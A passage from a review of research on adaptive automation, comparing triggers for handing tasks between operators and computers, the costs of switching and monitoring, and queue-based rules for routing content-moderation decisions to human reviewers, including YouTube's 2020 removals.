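However, the experiment does not show that the gauge triggered help at the right moments, because the only comparison group had no help. The researchers also ran the system fully automatically, without people, to find the most it could achieve. A group that received the same minutes of help regardless of its scores might have done just as well.

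### One person and two robots

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports an experiment for the US Army that compared triggered help with help that everybody received. Sixteen young adults supervised an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle. In each five-minute mission, they had to identify 20 targets seen by the aircraft, decide what to do each time the ground vehicle stopped, respond to radio messages, and notice when an icon moved on a map.

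A program helped participants by identifying the aircraft's targets. It started halfway through every mission under the "static" arrangement, but under the "adaptive" one it started then only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the four icon movements so far. Once started, it ran until the mission ended. Each participant worked under both arrangements and without the program, in a balanced order.

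| | No program | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants noticed about 35 per cent more icon movements with adaptive help than with static help, though the paper gives the improvement as 54 per cent in one place and 34 in another. They also responded to more radio messages with adaptive help. The differences in icon movements noticed and in workload were statistically significant, but the difference in the questions was not.

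The two arrangements gave almost identical help, so these results are weaker evidence for a performance trigger than they appear. The program started in all 64 static missions and in 60 of the 64 adaptive ones, always at about the same moment. If participants had done as well as under static help in those 60 missions and noticed every movement in the other four, the adaptive average would have been 46.5 per cent, less than four points above the static one, but the actual difference was 15 points.

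Most of the difference must therefore come from missions in which people had the same program at the same time. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same statistical results when they left out the participants for whom the program had not started. The explanation may be chance or some unnoticed difference between the missions, but it is very unlikely to be better timing.

They also argue that adaptive help evens out differences between people. Three participants noticed enough movements in their first attempt at the easier missions to go without help. The other 13 received it and caught up with them in the second half. But some catching up would be expected even without help, because four movements are too few to measure a person's attention well. Someone who notices 25 per cent of movements in the long run has a 26 per cent chance of noticing at least two out of four and going without help,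 while someone who usually notices 60 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of noticing one or none. After such a lucky or unlucky start, both will tend to return to their usual level.

A computer that counts waiting faults doesn't have this problem, since it can count them exactly. A related problem is that a short run of bad luck can create a long queue even if the operator is not overloaded in general. Help is still useful then, because the queue delays the tasks in it.

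### Performance or heart rate?

In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, Lagu directly compared two triggers, the person's performance and heart rate. When the trigger called for a change, the computer reallocated either all or part of the task.

Adaptive allocation reduced errors, but the effect of the trigger depended on the size of the change. Using heart rate to trigger partial changes led to nearly 114 per cent more errors than the other three combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. Heart rate was therefore as good a trigger as performance when the reallocation was complete. Heart rate may be too slow or irregular a signal to guide a series of small adjustments.

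Lagu also examined how long the level of automation took to settle and found no strong evidence that it did so within 30 minutes. Chu and Rouse's runs lasted less than 20 minutes. Results from such short experiments may describe an adjustment period rather than how a person and a computer would ordinarily work together.

The two triggers may also have produced different amounts of help. Comparing them can help a designer choose between these particular systems, but it can't show which signal better identifies when a person needs help.

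### The same help at a different time

The amount of automation affects people even when its timing is unrelated to their workload. Kaber and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Kaber in which the computer took over on a fixed schedule. Longer periods of automation seemed to lower participants' ratings of mental load. A trigger that happens to give the computer control for longer can therefore seem more effective than it is.

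Frequent switching may also affect performance in itself. In a 1995 study by Scallen, Hancock and Duley, six pilots tracked a target more accurately when automation switched on and off every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60, although the schedule did not depend on their workload. A fair test of timing must therefore keep the total amount of help and the number of switches the same across conditions.

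In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) tested 36 students in three groups at NASA. The students did a tracking task, which the computer took over at times, while listening for rare high tones among low ones. In the first group, the switching depended on each student's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

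The computer calculated an index of engagement by dividing the strength of the student's beta brain waves by the combined strength of the alpha and theta waves. It compared the index with the student's average from a baseline period. When the index was above this average, the computer took over the tracking, and when it was below, the student had to track again. Unlike most queue rules, this one gave work to people with too little to do as well as taking it from people with too much. The researchers also tried the rule in reverse.

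An earlier version of the system reacted to whether the index was rising or falling, so it might take the task away from a drowsy person who had just become slightly less drowsy. The baseline was meant to prevent this, and it also allowed for differences between people.

Pope and two colleagues selected the index in 1995 by comparing how several indices behaved under the normal and reversed rules. If an index responds to the task, the normal rule should cause frequent switching, because each handover soon changes the signal that led to it. The reversed rule should cause longer and more irregular periods between switches, because each handover reinforces the signal. This index showed the clearest contrast, which is good evidence that it is sensitive. It is not very diagnostic, though, because a single number for engagement cannot show whether the person's eyes, ears or hands are overloaded.

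Each student in the second group was a yoked control, who received the same sequence of handovers as a student in the first group, regardless of the second student's own EEG. The third group received random sequences that were representative of the first group's.

The first group tracked significantly more accurately than either of the others and rated their workload lower. They also had larger brain responses to the tones, as the researchers expected of people with more attention to spare. The yoked group had the same handovers for the same lengths of time, so neither the amount of help nor the number of switches can explain its poorer results, and the timing of the handovers apparently mattered.

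This is the best evidence for workload-triggered help among these experiments, although the groups were small and each had different people. It doesn't show that switching is better than constant help, because if the computer had tracked all the time, there would have been no human tracking to compare. It also doesn't show that an EEG is a better trigger than queue length, since a continuous tracking task has no queue.

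Glenn Wilson and Chris Russell also compared triggered help with help at random times, in *Performance Enhancement in a UAV Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (2007). Their participants controlled simulated uninhabited aircraft while a neural network, a program that learns from examples, estimated their workload from bodily signals. Help triggered by these estimates improved performance more than random help did. It also worked better when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered it for each person instead of using a group average. That supports the idea that people need different thresholds, which one fixed queue length cannot provide.

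### Help that never stops

Comparisons with yoked and random controls do not show whether the computer should ever turn off. Hilburn and colleagues reported an experiment in 1997 that included an always-on condition, which Chu and Rouse's experiment lacked. As Kaber and colleagues describe it, experienced air traffic controllers handled simulated arrivals with a tool that calculated flight paths, detected conflicts and suggested solutions. The tool was always off, always on, or on only in heavy traffic. The heavy-traffic condition resembles a queue rule because the help was triggered by the amount of traffic rather than by signs of strain in the controller. This condition led to the smallest increase in mental workload.

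A tool can make workload rise less without making it lower overall. In an invented example, heavy traffic adds 20 points to a controller's workload, and the tool removes 10 whenever it is on. Without the tool, workload rises from 40 points in light traffic to 60 in heavy traffic. With the tool always on, it rises from 30 to 50. If the tool comes on only in heavy traffic, workload rises from 40 to 50. This is the smallest increase, but keeping the tool always on gives the controller the same workload in heavy traffic and a lower one in light traffic. The switched tool would be preferable only to someone who believed that 30 points was too low.

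Hilburn also measured the controllers' pupils, which widen with mental effort. In heavy traffic, pupil size was about the same whether the tool was always off or always on. Hilburn suggests that the pupils may already have been so wide that more effort made no visible difference. If so, pupil size would be a poor trigger when a controller most needs help. It could still show when a controller in light traffic is starting to get busy.

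More recent work still uses the same kinds of trigger. Johnson (2025) lists events and indices of workload and performance as triggers, and cites a 2004 laboratory study by Kaber and Endsley as evidence that adaptive automation can improve performance over fully manual and fully automatic control. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), discusses how transparency and handoffs affect workload, trust and pilots' awareness of the situation. These factors affect how well a handover works, whatever signal starts it.

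### How much the timing of a queue trigger is worth

None of these experiments compared queue length with another trigger while keeping the amount of help the same. That amount is hard to define for a queue, because a computer that switches on when five faults are waiting has work to do at once, while one that switches on at a random moment may have nothing to do.

In the earlier worked example, a computer that worked whenever five or more events were present was on 7.5 per cent of the time and cut the average delay from 5.00 minutes to 2.34. Suppose instead that it comes on at random for brief moments, and helps only if at least two events are present. If it is on for the same 7.5 per cent of the time, the average delay is 3.70 minutes. It also completes little more than half as many events, because there are often fewer than two present when it comes on.

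A computer switched on at random must be on about 15 per cent of the time to complete as many events as the queue-triggered one. The average delay is then 2.98 minutes, still about 40 seconds longer than with the queue trigger. By this calculation, about three-quarters of the original reduction in delay comes from the work the computer does, and the rest from doing it when the queue is long.

This advantage follows from the arithmetic of queues and does not depend on the operator's mental state. The case for a gauge, a heart monitor or an EEG is that it might also detect when a person is about to make mistakes, or has so little to do that their attention is drifting. To test any of these against queue length, an experimenter would have to let each signal start the computer, equalise the number of faults the computer clears, and compare the person's errors and missed alarms as well as the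 delays.

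## What switching costs the operator and the system

Heyman's formula uses a single figure for the cost of one start and one stop. When a computer shares work with a person, that figure has to cover several effects. The person may perform poorly for a while after taking a task back, may suffer from frequent switching, may lose track of what the computer has done, and must spend some effort managing the arrangement. Switching may also have an offsetting benefit, because people who occasionally do a task by hand seem better at catching the computer's mistakes.

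### Taking a task back

In *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992) measured the cost of taking a task back from the computer. Twenty people from the US Naval Research Laboratory, two of them licensed pilots, tracked an enemy aircraft with a joystick and also judged whether approaching targets were hostile or neutral. The computer took over the judgements whenever tracking became hard, and the participant took them back when it became easier. They measured the cost as the difference in response time between the participant's first judgement after taking the task back and the seventh, about a minute later.

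Each participant used one of four interfaces, which combined either a simulated radar display with moving symbols or a table of targets with either a touchscreen or a keypad for answering. People with the radar display and the touchscreen were as quick on the first judgement as on the seventh. People with only one of these features were clearly slower at first and then recovered. Those with the table and the keypad were slow on both judgements, so a small difference between early and late responses can also mean that a person was slow throughout.

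The differences between interfaces were statistically significant among the 12 participants who came back four months later, and the original session gave similar results. But each interface had only five people, and across all judgements the interfaces did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. The disruption from switching seems to have been brief, except with the table and keypad, where further analysis suggested that people might still have trouble after a minute if targets came at a high rate. Faults also come at a high rate in the periods when a backlog forms.

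The best display depended on the judgement. When the computer had already coloured a target as hostile or neutral and the participant only had to confirm the colour, the table led to a smaller delay after a handback than the radar display. The radar display was better for targets that had to be judged by their behaviour, such as a fighter's heading. Unexpectedly, people who used a touchscreen tracked the enemy aircraft less well just after the handback than people who used a keypad, although they had been tracking all along. Ballas and colleagues think that pointing at a screen makes it harder to steer with a joystick. An experimenter who measured only the task that was handed back would miss this effect.

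Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues found no such deficit in an experiment described in the Navy report edited by Morrison. Twenty-four non-pilots did three tasks in a simple flight simulation: tracking, watching engine dials and managing fuel. They worked for ten minutes by hand, ten minutes with one task automated and another ten by hand, and repeated this four times. They performed on average 3.75 per cent better after the automated period than before it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

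The two results are compatible, because Hilburn and colleagues averaged over ten minutes. If people are 20 per cent slower for the first minute after taking a task back, their ten-minute average is only 2 per cent slower, and a little practice could cancel that out. The slowdown hardly matters over a whole flight, but it can matter a great deal if something urgent happens in that first minute.

Switching can hurt performance even when the computer does not take over the whole job. *Cognitive Aspects and Behavioral Effects of Transitions Between Levels of Automation* (Di Nocera, 2007) summarises a 2005 experiment by Di Nocera, Lorenz and Parasuraman on shifts between levels of automation, in which the computer does more or less of the same job. Performance suffered when people dropped one way of working and took up another, and the effect varied with the difficulty of the task and the person's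 workload at the time. In a later experiment with a simple task that required quick hand movements in response to the screen, Di Nocera again found that performance suffered when the level changed but not while it stayed the same. The proposed explanation is that people prepare for a task as a whole, with its own rules for what to notice and do, and that a new level of automation means new rules.

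If switching harms performance more when workload is high, a queue rule turns the computer on at a bad time, when the person is busiest. It turns the computer off at a good time, when little is left to do, if the lower threshold is low enough. In Ballas and colleagues' study, however, activity picked up just before participants had to resume the task.

Chu and Rouse's pilot also had less to resume. The computer worked on the checklists alongside him, so he never stopped doing them, and when it switched off he went back to handling all of the faults himself. The deficits in these experiments come from people who had lost a task entirely or had to do it differently, so they are probably larger than any this kind of backup would cause. The harder transition in that cockpit was the autopilot failure, when the pilot had to resume flying without warning.

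### How often is too often?

Studies disagree on whether frequent switching harms performance. Scallen, Hancock and Duley's six pilots tracked best on the shortest cycle, with a switch every 15 seconds. But Hilburn and colleagues found that all performance measures declined with more switches, which ranged from three to ten in 20 minutes. Their participants managed fuel and watched dials by hand throughout. In some sessions they could hand over the tracking when they liked, and in others the computer imposed a sequence of handovers taken from another participant.

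This second result is preliminary. Participants who were struggling may have called for help more often in the sessions where they could choose, which would make switching look harmful even if it was not. The imposed sequences avoid this problem, but the report does not give their results separately. Each automated spell lasted exactly two minutes, so people with more switches also had more automation. That should have left them more attention for the dials and the fuel, which makes the decline harder to dismiss.

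The disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. In tracking, the screen always shows the current error, so a pilot needs to remember almost nothing from before the switch. A pilot has little to recover after 15 seconds away but may have lost the feel of the controls after a minute. In fuel management, what an open pump means depends on how full the tanks are and which other pumps are running, so the pilot may need time to work out the situation again after each interruption. Checklists are somewhere in between, because a person can start a new one at any time but has to find the place again after an interruption halfway through.

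How often control switches also depends on how the computer measures workload. Morrison and two co-authors warn that control may switch back and forth often if the trigger reacts to small changes in workload. A count of faults is steadier than a brain-wave index, but it changes with every arrival and every repair, so control could still switch often if there is no gap between the thresholds.

### Losing track of the task

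People who resume a task need to know its current state. Ballas and colleagues' participants could say afterwards roughly what had happened while the computer was in charge, such as the number of targets, but not the details. Those who used the radar display felt more aware of the situation than those who used the table. They also noticed that activity increased shortly before each handback, which the table users did not, although the same targets appeared at the same times on both displays.

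A computer's mistake is more serious when nobody notices it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to track and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for engine malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunction the system missed. People who did all three tasks by hand detected over 75 per cent of the malfunctions. With the automatic system, which left them less to do, they caught only about 32 per cent of those it missed. The decline was apparent after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots showed a smaller drop, from about 70 per cent by hand to 55 per cent under automation.

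In a related study, the same researchers varied how often the automation failed. People missed more failures when its reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, than when it changed over time. Those who caught more failures showed no measurable drop in performance on their other tasks, despite the extra checking. Even so, deliberately making a computer less predictable would be an impractical remedy in a cockpit.

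The Navy researchers found that people supervised an automated task much worse when the right response depended on the task's history, as in fuel management, than when a given signal always meant the same thing.

Designers have proposed intermediate levels of automation to keep the operator involved, reasoning that someone who still does part of a job will know its state. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores this approach in a control task. According to Di Nocera, studies of sudden automation failures typically found that people did worse when they returned to manual control if the preceding level of automation was higher.

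But in a 2002 study of a complex fault-management task, Lorenz, Di Nocera and two colleagues found that more automation did not necessarily worsen performance after a failure, as long as the display helped people gather information while the computer worked. With a moderate level of automation, participants concentrated on carrying out the repairs by hand and paid less attention to how these affected the rest of the system. A later experiment reduced this problem with a display that brought together information on the state of the fault. Working on part of a task therefore doesn't guarantee that an operator understands the whole. This is a concern for backups that switch on when the queue grows, because a pilot working through one checklist cannot see the dials or what the computer is doing to the other systems.

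### The work of managing a helper

When a computer takes over tasks only some of the time, the operator has to notice when it starts, work out which tasks it has taken, check them if it can fail, and decide whether to intervene. Gluckman, Carmody and colleagues measured some of this extra work for the Navy by comparing full automation of a task with partial automation. In the dial-watching task, partial automation meant that participants who saw a signal also had to decide whether they or the computer should respond. Morrison reports that this arrangement raised participants' workload ratings and left them with relatively poor awareness of how the automation was performing.

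Chu and Rouse's participants reported less effort when the computer was available, although they too shared a set of dials with it. The time each job took probably explains the difference from the Navy task. There, responding to a dial only required pressing a button, so working out whether a signal was the operator's or the computer's could take as long as responding to it. In Chu and Rouse's task, a checklist took several seconds, and a flashing symbol already showed which one the computer had chosen. Sharing a task with a computer is worthwhile only if each job takes much longer than finding out who will do it.

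System-ordered handovers did slightly worse in Hilburn and colleagues' comparison, possibly because being switched without asking is a burden in itself. Surprise cannot fully explain the difference, because the computer displayed a warning before each change it imposed. Perhaps people who choose when to switch first bring their other tasks to a convenient stopping point.

Checking the computer's work is the part of the burden most likely to grow outside the laboratory. If the computer is occasionally wrong, the pilot must either spend time checking it or miss some of its mistakes. The monitoring experiments suggest that after 20 minutes many people will have drifted towards missing mistakes.

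### Ten minutes of doing it by hand

Parasuraman, Mouloua and colleagues tested whether a period of manual work could restore people's vigilance. Eighteen non-pilots did the same three tasks in ten-minute blocks, with the automatic system checking for engine malfunctions. One group kept the automation throughout. A second group looked for the malfunctions themselves in the fifth block, then went back to automation. A third group did so only if their detection rate had been too low, a limit that Hilburn and colleagues give as 57 per cent.

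During the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35 per cent of the malfunctions that the system missed. In the first block after the manual one, the two groups that had done manual work caught about 60 per cent on average, compared with roughly 30 per cent in the group that had not. The benefit therefore outlasted the manual period. It then faded over the remaining blocks, at about the same rate as vigilance had first declined, according to Morrison. Experienced pilots also benefited.

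Another experiment added a second manual block half an hour after the first. Detection stayed significantly better than at the start until the experiment ended after two hours. Parasuraman and his co-workers suggest that repeating manual blocks regularly could prevent the decline indefinitely. Two hours is too short to establish this, and people might get used to the interruptions as they did to the automation.

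The control group's work was never interrupted, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of doing the task itself from the effects of a short rest, a reminder to watch the dials or practice at another task, which might also have revived people's attention. Comparing the experimental groups doesn't help much. The results were about equally good whether everybody had the manual block or only people with poor scores. But the average score was 35 per cent and the limit was 57, so most people in the latter group probably fell below the limit, and both groups had nearly the same treatment.

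These results support switching automation off occasionally, but they give little support for using queue length to decide when, because the manual block came at a fixed time or after poor monitoring. A queue rule might even keep automation on when it should be switched off, since in a long busy period the computer would stay on as long as the backlog lasted, which could easily be more than 20 minutes. If a designer then forced the pilot to take over everything for ten minutes, the backlog would grow when the workload was already high.

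In the earlier worked example, however, the computer starts at five events and stops at four, so an average run lasts only 50 seconds. The pilot does the same kind of work by hand during and between runs, so a scheduled manual period is less necessary than in a system that automates a task for 40 minutes. Vigilance could still decline over many short runs if the pilot learned to trust the computer, but none of these experiments examined that.

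### Thresholds that allow for the cost

Experiments directly support two remedies, which are keeping the task's state in view on a display and returning the operator to manual work during long automated periods. The others are reasonable inferences, or features that experimenters built into their systems without testing them against an alternative. A designer could combine several of these remedies with a queue rule.

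**A wider gap between the thresholds.** A gap makes changes rarer and handbacks easier. If the computer in the worked example always starts at five events, lowering the number at which it stops gives these results:

| Computer stops at | Average time in the system | Average length of a run | Average time between starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 events | 2.34 minutes | 50 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 3 events | 2.19 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds | 19 minutes |
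| 2 events | 2.05 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 1 event | 1.94 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 28 minutes |

Most of the reduction in starts comes from the first step or two. If a person performs badly for a full minute after each handback, those minutes make up 9 per cent of the time when the computer stops at four events, 5 per cent when it stops at three and under 4 per cent when it stops at one. A lapse also does less harm when the queue is short. Losing ten seconds with four events present delays all four by ten seconds, and may also delay any that arrive before the queue clears. With one event present, the same lapse delays only that event and perhaps a few later arrivals. The gap also keeps the computer in control for more of the time. Kaber and colleagues used a gap in the gauge experiment but did not compare it with a rule that had none, so its effect on people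 is known only from calculation.

Hilburn and colleagues fixed each automated spell at two minutes, which gives the operator a definite period to plan around. They did not try other lengths. In the example without a gap, a two-minute minimum time on would lengthen more than two-thirds of the runs, but the computer could still come back on too soon. After it stops at four events, there is a 44 per cent chance that a new event arrives before the operator finishes one, and the computer then starts again after half a minute on average. A minimum time off would prevent this, but it would deny help to an operator whose backlog was growing. A gap avoids that problem because the computer keeps helping until the backlog clears.

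**Advance notice.** Both Hilburn's group and Parasuraman's warned participants before a change, but neither had a comparison group without a warning. In Ballas and colleagues' experiment, people with the radar display could anticipate the handbacks, and the researchers think this may have improved their performance. Di Nocera cites evidence that preparation helps people resume an interrupted task and asks whether it also helps them adjust to a new level of automation. A queue rule makes notice easy to give, because the screen can show how many events are waiting and the number at which the computer will stop. Without a gap between the starting and stopping numbers, the notice is of little use, since the next repair may end the run. If the computer stops at one event, the handback comes on average 50 seconds after the count first falls to two.

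Letting the computer finish its current checklist before it stops would spare the pilot a half-completed repair, and if the computer is as fast as the pilot, it would not add to the average delay. *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation* (Goodrich and Boer, 2003), a study of cruise control for cars, recommends that the operator always know who does what and when. If the limits of the automation are hard to see, Goodrich and Boer want it to indicate clearly when it ends its own activity. Their examples are jobs with an obvious end, such as parking or changing lanes, and a checklist has one too. Chu and Rouse's computer went beyond finishing one checklist and continued until no fault needed service. They did not test this against an earlier stop, so their results cannot show how much the clean finish helped the pilots.

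## Shared queues in working systems

Few of the early aids reached everyday use. Andes and Rouse (1992), in *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, wrote that most aids for operators of complex systems had been unsuccessful. Many never went into service, and operators often didn't use the ones that did. Andes and Rouse blamed rigid designs, in which the computer does everything it can and the person does whatever is left, and saw adaptive aiding as the remedy.

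Designers had little evidence to guide their choice of trigger. Andes and Rouse asked several of them to specify aids for a fighter mission. Each designer made consistent choices, but the designers differed greatly in what they chose and what information they used. Andes and Rouse thought it would be impractical, and perhaps unimaginable, to settle all such choices by experiment. The trigger in a working system may therefore depend as much on who designed the system as on any test.

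### Rules that a commander sets before the battle

The Aegis ship-defence system changes modes when certain events occur, such as an enemy aircraft coming within a set range, regardless of how many tasks are waiting for its operators. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues listed a manual mode, in which people control everything, besides the two automated modes mentioned earlier, in which the system either prepares a missile for a person to fire or runs the defences alone.

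The commander's rules reduce the crew's workload in combat by settling some decisions in advance. Aegis uses a few simple rules so that the planner can understand their consequences. A rule that also depended on how busy the crew was would be harder to predict, because the same aircraft at the same range could get a different response from one minute to the next.

Parasuraman and colleagues criticised the system for ignoring the operators' actual workload and performance. Twenty unidentified aircraft just outside the set range could overwhelm the crew without triggering the automation, while a single aircraft inside it would trigger the automation even if the crew had nothing else to do. But for the most urgent threats, responding to a single target is probably right, because a rule that waited for a longer queue would respond too late to one incoming missile. As with Inagaki's take-off decisions,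 the choice depends on whether a person has time to act. Queue length is a better guide when each task can wait a while and the harm comes from many of them waiting at once.

### When people are the backup

Social media companies must decide which posts to remove, but they have far too many for people to read. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023. That is four million posts a month for each reviewer, or about seven a second in a 160-hour working month. A classifier, a program that estimates how harmful a post is, must therefore make nearly all the decisions, and people can check only a few.

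According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically use two fixed thresholds to choose which posts people review. The platform removes a post if its estimated harm is above the upper threshold, keeps it if the estimate is below the lower one, and sends it to a reviewer if the estimate is in between. The thresholds don't change with the number of posts waiting for review.

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes the queue into account. In their model, at most one post arrives in each short period. The classifier uses only the post's type, meaning features such as a sensitive word. Each post has a cost for every period in which people can view it, positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign. The classifier may have the average cost for a type, but only a human reviewer can discover the cost of a particular post.

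The computer makes three decisions:

1. It keeps or removes the post at once, according to the average cost of its type.
2. It decides whether to add the post to the review queue.
3. At the end of each period, it chooses one waiting post for review. The chance of finishing the review in that period depends on the number of reviewers and how long that type of post takes. If the reviewer finds that the first decision was wrong, the platform reverses it.

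The second decision depends on how much the platform would lose by leaving the post unchecked. Suppose that 30 per cent of posts of some type are harmful, and that the platform loses 1 unit per period for each harmful post it keeps up and each harmless post it removes. The average loss per post per period is then 0.3 if the platform keeps all posts of this type and 0.7 if it removes them all, so the computer keeps them. If people view each post for 100 periods, the expected loss over its lifetime is 30. For a type of post that is harmful only 5 per cent of the time, the loss is 5.

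Checking a post avoids most of this loss but makes later posts wait longer. Lykouris and Weng estimate the cost of that delay by the number of posts of the same type already in the queue. If r is the expected loss per period without a review, ℓ the number of periods for which people view the post, and Q the number of posts of its type already waiting, the computer sends the post for review when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q.

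The constant β determines how much delay the platform accepts in exchange for more reviews. Lykouris and Weng set it to one divided by the square root of the product of the number of types and the longest lifetime. With the two types in the example, β is about 0.07. The computer then sends a post of the riskier type for review if no more than two of that type are waiting, and a post of the safer type only if none are.

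This queue threshold works in the opposite direction from Chu and Rouse's. In their cockpit, a long queue brought in the computer, whereas here the computer has already decided and a long queue means that nobody checks its decision. Both rules leave more to the computer when people fall behind. But the moderation rule needs no gap between an upper and a lower threshold, because each post either joins the queue or doesn't, and no person has to give up a task and take it back.

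The rule also improves on fixed thresholds by accounting for the stakes as well as the average. For example, one type of post might have a cost that is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1. Its average is zero, exactly on the borderline, but a wrong decision matters very little, and r is only 0.05. Another type might have a cost of 10 one time in ten and −2 otherwise. Its average of −0.8 makes it look harmless, but if all such posts are kept, the harmful tenth adds an average cost of 1 per post and period. Fixed thresholds around zero would send the first type to the reviewers, who would do far more good checking the second.

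### Why ignoring the queue fails

Lykouris and Weng prove that reviewing no posts and reviewing every post can both perform badly. In their example, one post arrives each period, and reviewers finish a review in half of the periods on average. If every post goes to review, the queue grows by about one post every two periods. Before long, reviewers spend all their time on posts that have waited so long that nobody reads them any more.

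The example is simple enough to calculate the loss under each policy. Suppose that an unchecked post loses 1 for each period in which people can view it, and that reviewers take the oldest post first. In the long run, the average loss per post is:

| Policy | Post viewed for 100 periods | Post viewed for 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 100 | 10,000 |
| Review everything | 100 | 10,000 |
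| Lykouris and Weng's rule | 61 | 5,101 |
| Ideal: review half of the posts without delay | 50 | 5,000 |

With a lifetime of 100 periods, the rule allows at most 11 posts to wait, so a post that gets a review waits 22 periods on average. With a lifetime of 10,000 periods, it allows up to 101, and the average wait rises to 202 periods, though that is only 2 per cent of the lifetime.

In general, when the costs of each type are known, the rule's excess loss over the ideal grows no faster than the square root of the longest lifetime. The excess for "review nothing" and "review everything" can grow in proportion to the lifetime. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no policy that always responds in the same way to the same situation can do better than square-root growth in every case. Fixed thresholds don't guarantee square-root growth, because in the worst case every post that arrives is of a type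 just outside the thresholds and the reviewers sit idle.

The guarantee holds even when arrivals and staffing change in ways the platform cannot predict, but it is weaker if the ideal policy has more time to make up for a shortage of reviewers. That time has to be limited, because a reviewer who arrives after people have stopped viewing a post cannot help with it.

Lykouris and Weng also simulated a platform whose staffing fluctuates. The simulation ran for 500,000 periods, with nine reviewers four-fifths of the time and two the rest. Posts were of two types, one usually harmless and the other close to the borderline. New posts arrived in 60 per cent of periods. Nine reviewers could finish a review in 45 per cent of periods, and two reviewers in 10 per cent.

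The queue-based rule stayed close to the ideal for every lifetime tested, from 50 to 500 periods. Five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. The most telling comparison is with a policy that calculated what share of each type to review from the arrival rates and number of reviewers at every moment, leaving out only the actual queue.

That policy sends the reviewers exactly as many posts as they can handle on average, so their occupancy is 100 per cent and they have no spare time to clear a backlog. The queue-based rule stops adding posts when a bunch arrives and resumes when the bunch clears. By the formula for β, at a lifetime of 500 periods the rule would let at most six borderline posts and two usually harmless ones wait.

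This is good evidence that a platform should watch the queue as well as the staffing, but it comes from a simulation with invented posts and reviewers who never make mistakes, however long they have been working or however many posts are waiting. If people judge less carefully when they are rushed or tired, a short queue, reviewed well, may be worth more than the model suggests. The simulation also didn't compare queue length with other measures of congestion, such as the expected wait in minutes.

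### Reviews also teach the classifier

The discussion so far has assumed that the computer is given the average harm of each type of post. In practice, it must estimate this from reviewers' decisions, which it receives only for the posts it sends them. If it never sends a certain type for review, any error in its estimate for that type goes uncorrected.

A common way to learn under uncertainty is to be optimistic. The computer estimates the benefit of a review at the highest value consistent with the data, so it tends to send unfamiliar types for review and corrects its estimate as results come in. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail when there is a queue.

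In their simulation, text posts were equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while 95 per cent of videos were harmful. Only texts arrived in the first 5,000 periods, and both kinds arrived in the next 95,000. People viewed texts for ten times as long, so the rule let about 35 texts wait for review but only about eight videos. The reviewers always took the next post from the longer queue. Because texts kept arriving faster than the reviewers could handle them, the text queue stayed longer, and the reviewers never reached any of the roughly 38,000 videos. Without any data on videos, the classifier estimated their average cost at zero and kept them whether or not they were harmful.

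Taking the longest queue first usually keeps delays under control, but here it prevented the classifier from learning anything about videos. Lykouris and Weng add a second queue for posts whose type the classifier hasn't yet learned well enough to decide whether to keep or remove them. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds only one at a time, so learning cannot use up all of their time. The extra loss from having to learn then shrinks the longer the system runs.

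A real platform has too many types of post to keep a queue for each, so Lykouris and Weng group types with similar review times and count the posts waiting in each group. The classifier also uses what it learns about one type to classify similar ones.

In moderation, the classifier learns from human reviews, so a platform that cuts reviews during a busy week may make its classifier worse in later weeks, even if the backlog has cleared by then. This reason for leaving work to people did not apply in the cockpit, where the computer made no errors and learned nothing from the pilot.

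### When YouTube lost its reviewers

YouTube's systems normally detect potentially harmful videos and send them to human reviewers, according to the company's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). The reviewers clear millions of these flagged videos each quarter. In the spring of 2020, YouTube had to rely on its classifiers far more than usual because the pandemic kept many reviewers at home.

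With far fewer reviewers, YouTube chose to let its automated systems remove more videos without review and accept more mistakes. The other option it saw was to limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in these areas more than tripled.

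YouTube also tried to limit the harm from mistakes. It stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that a video broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals.

Press accounts of YouTube's quarterly report give the main figures. The BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* reported six million removals in the first quarter, and Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gave the exact number for the second. The appeal counts come from the news site MyJoyOnline, and the counts of reinstated videos come from Tubefilter (2020).

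| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | 11,401,696 |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

Appeals rose about as fast as removals and stayed slightly below 3 per cent of them, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. If the first 166,000 appeals in the second quarter succeeded at the first quarter's rate, about three-quarters of the rest must have succeeded. This suggests that the extra removals included many more mistakes than usual.

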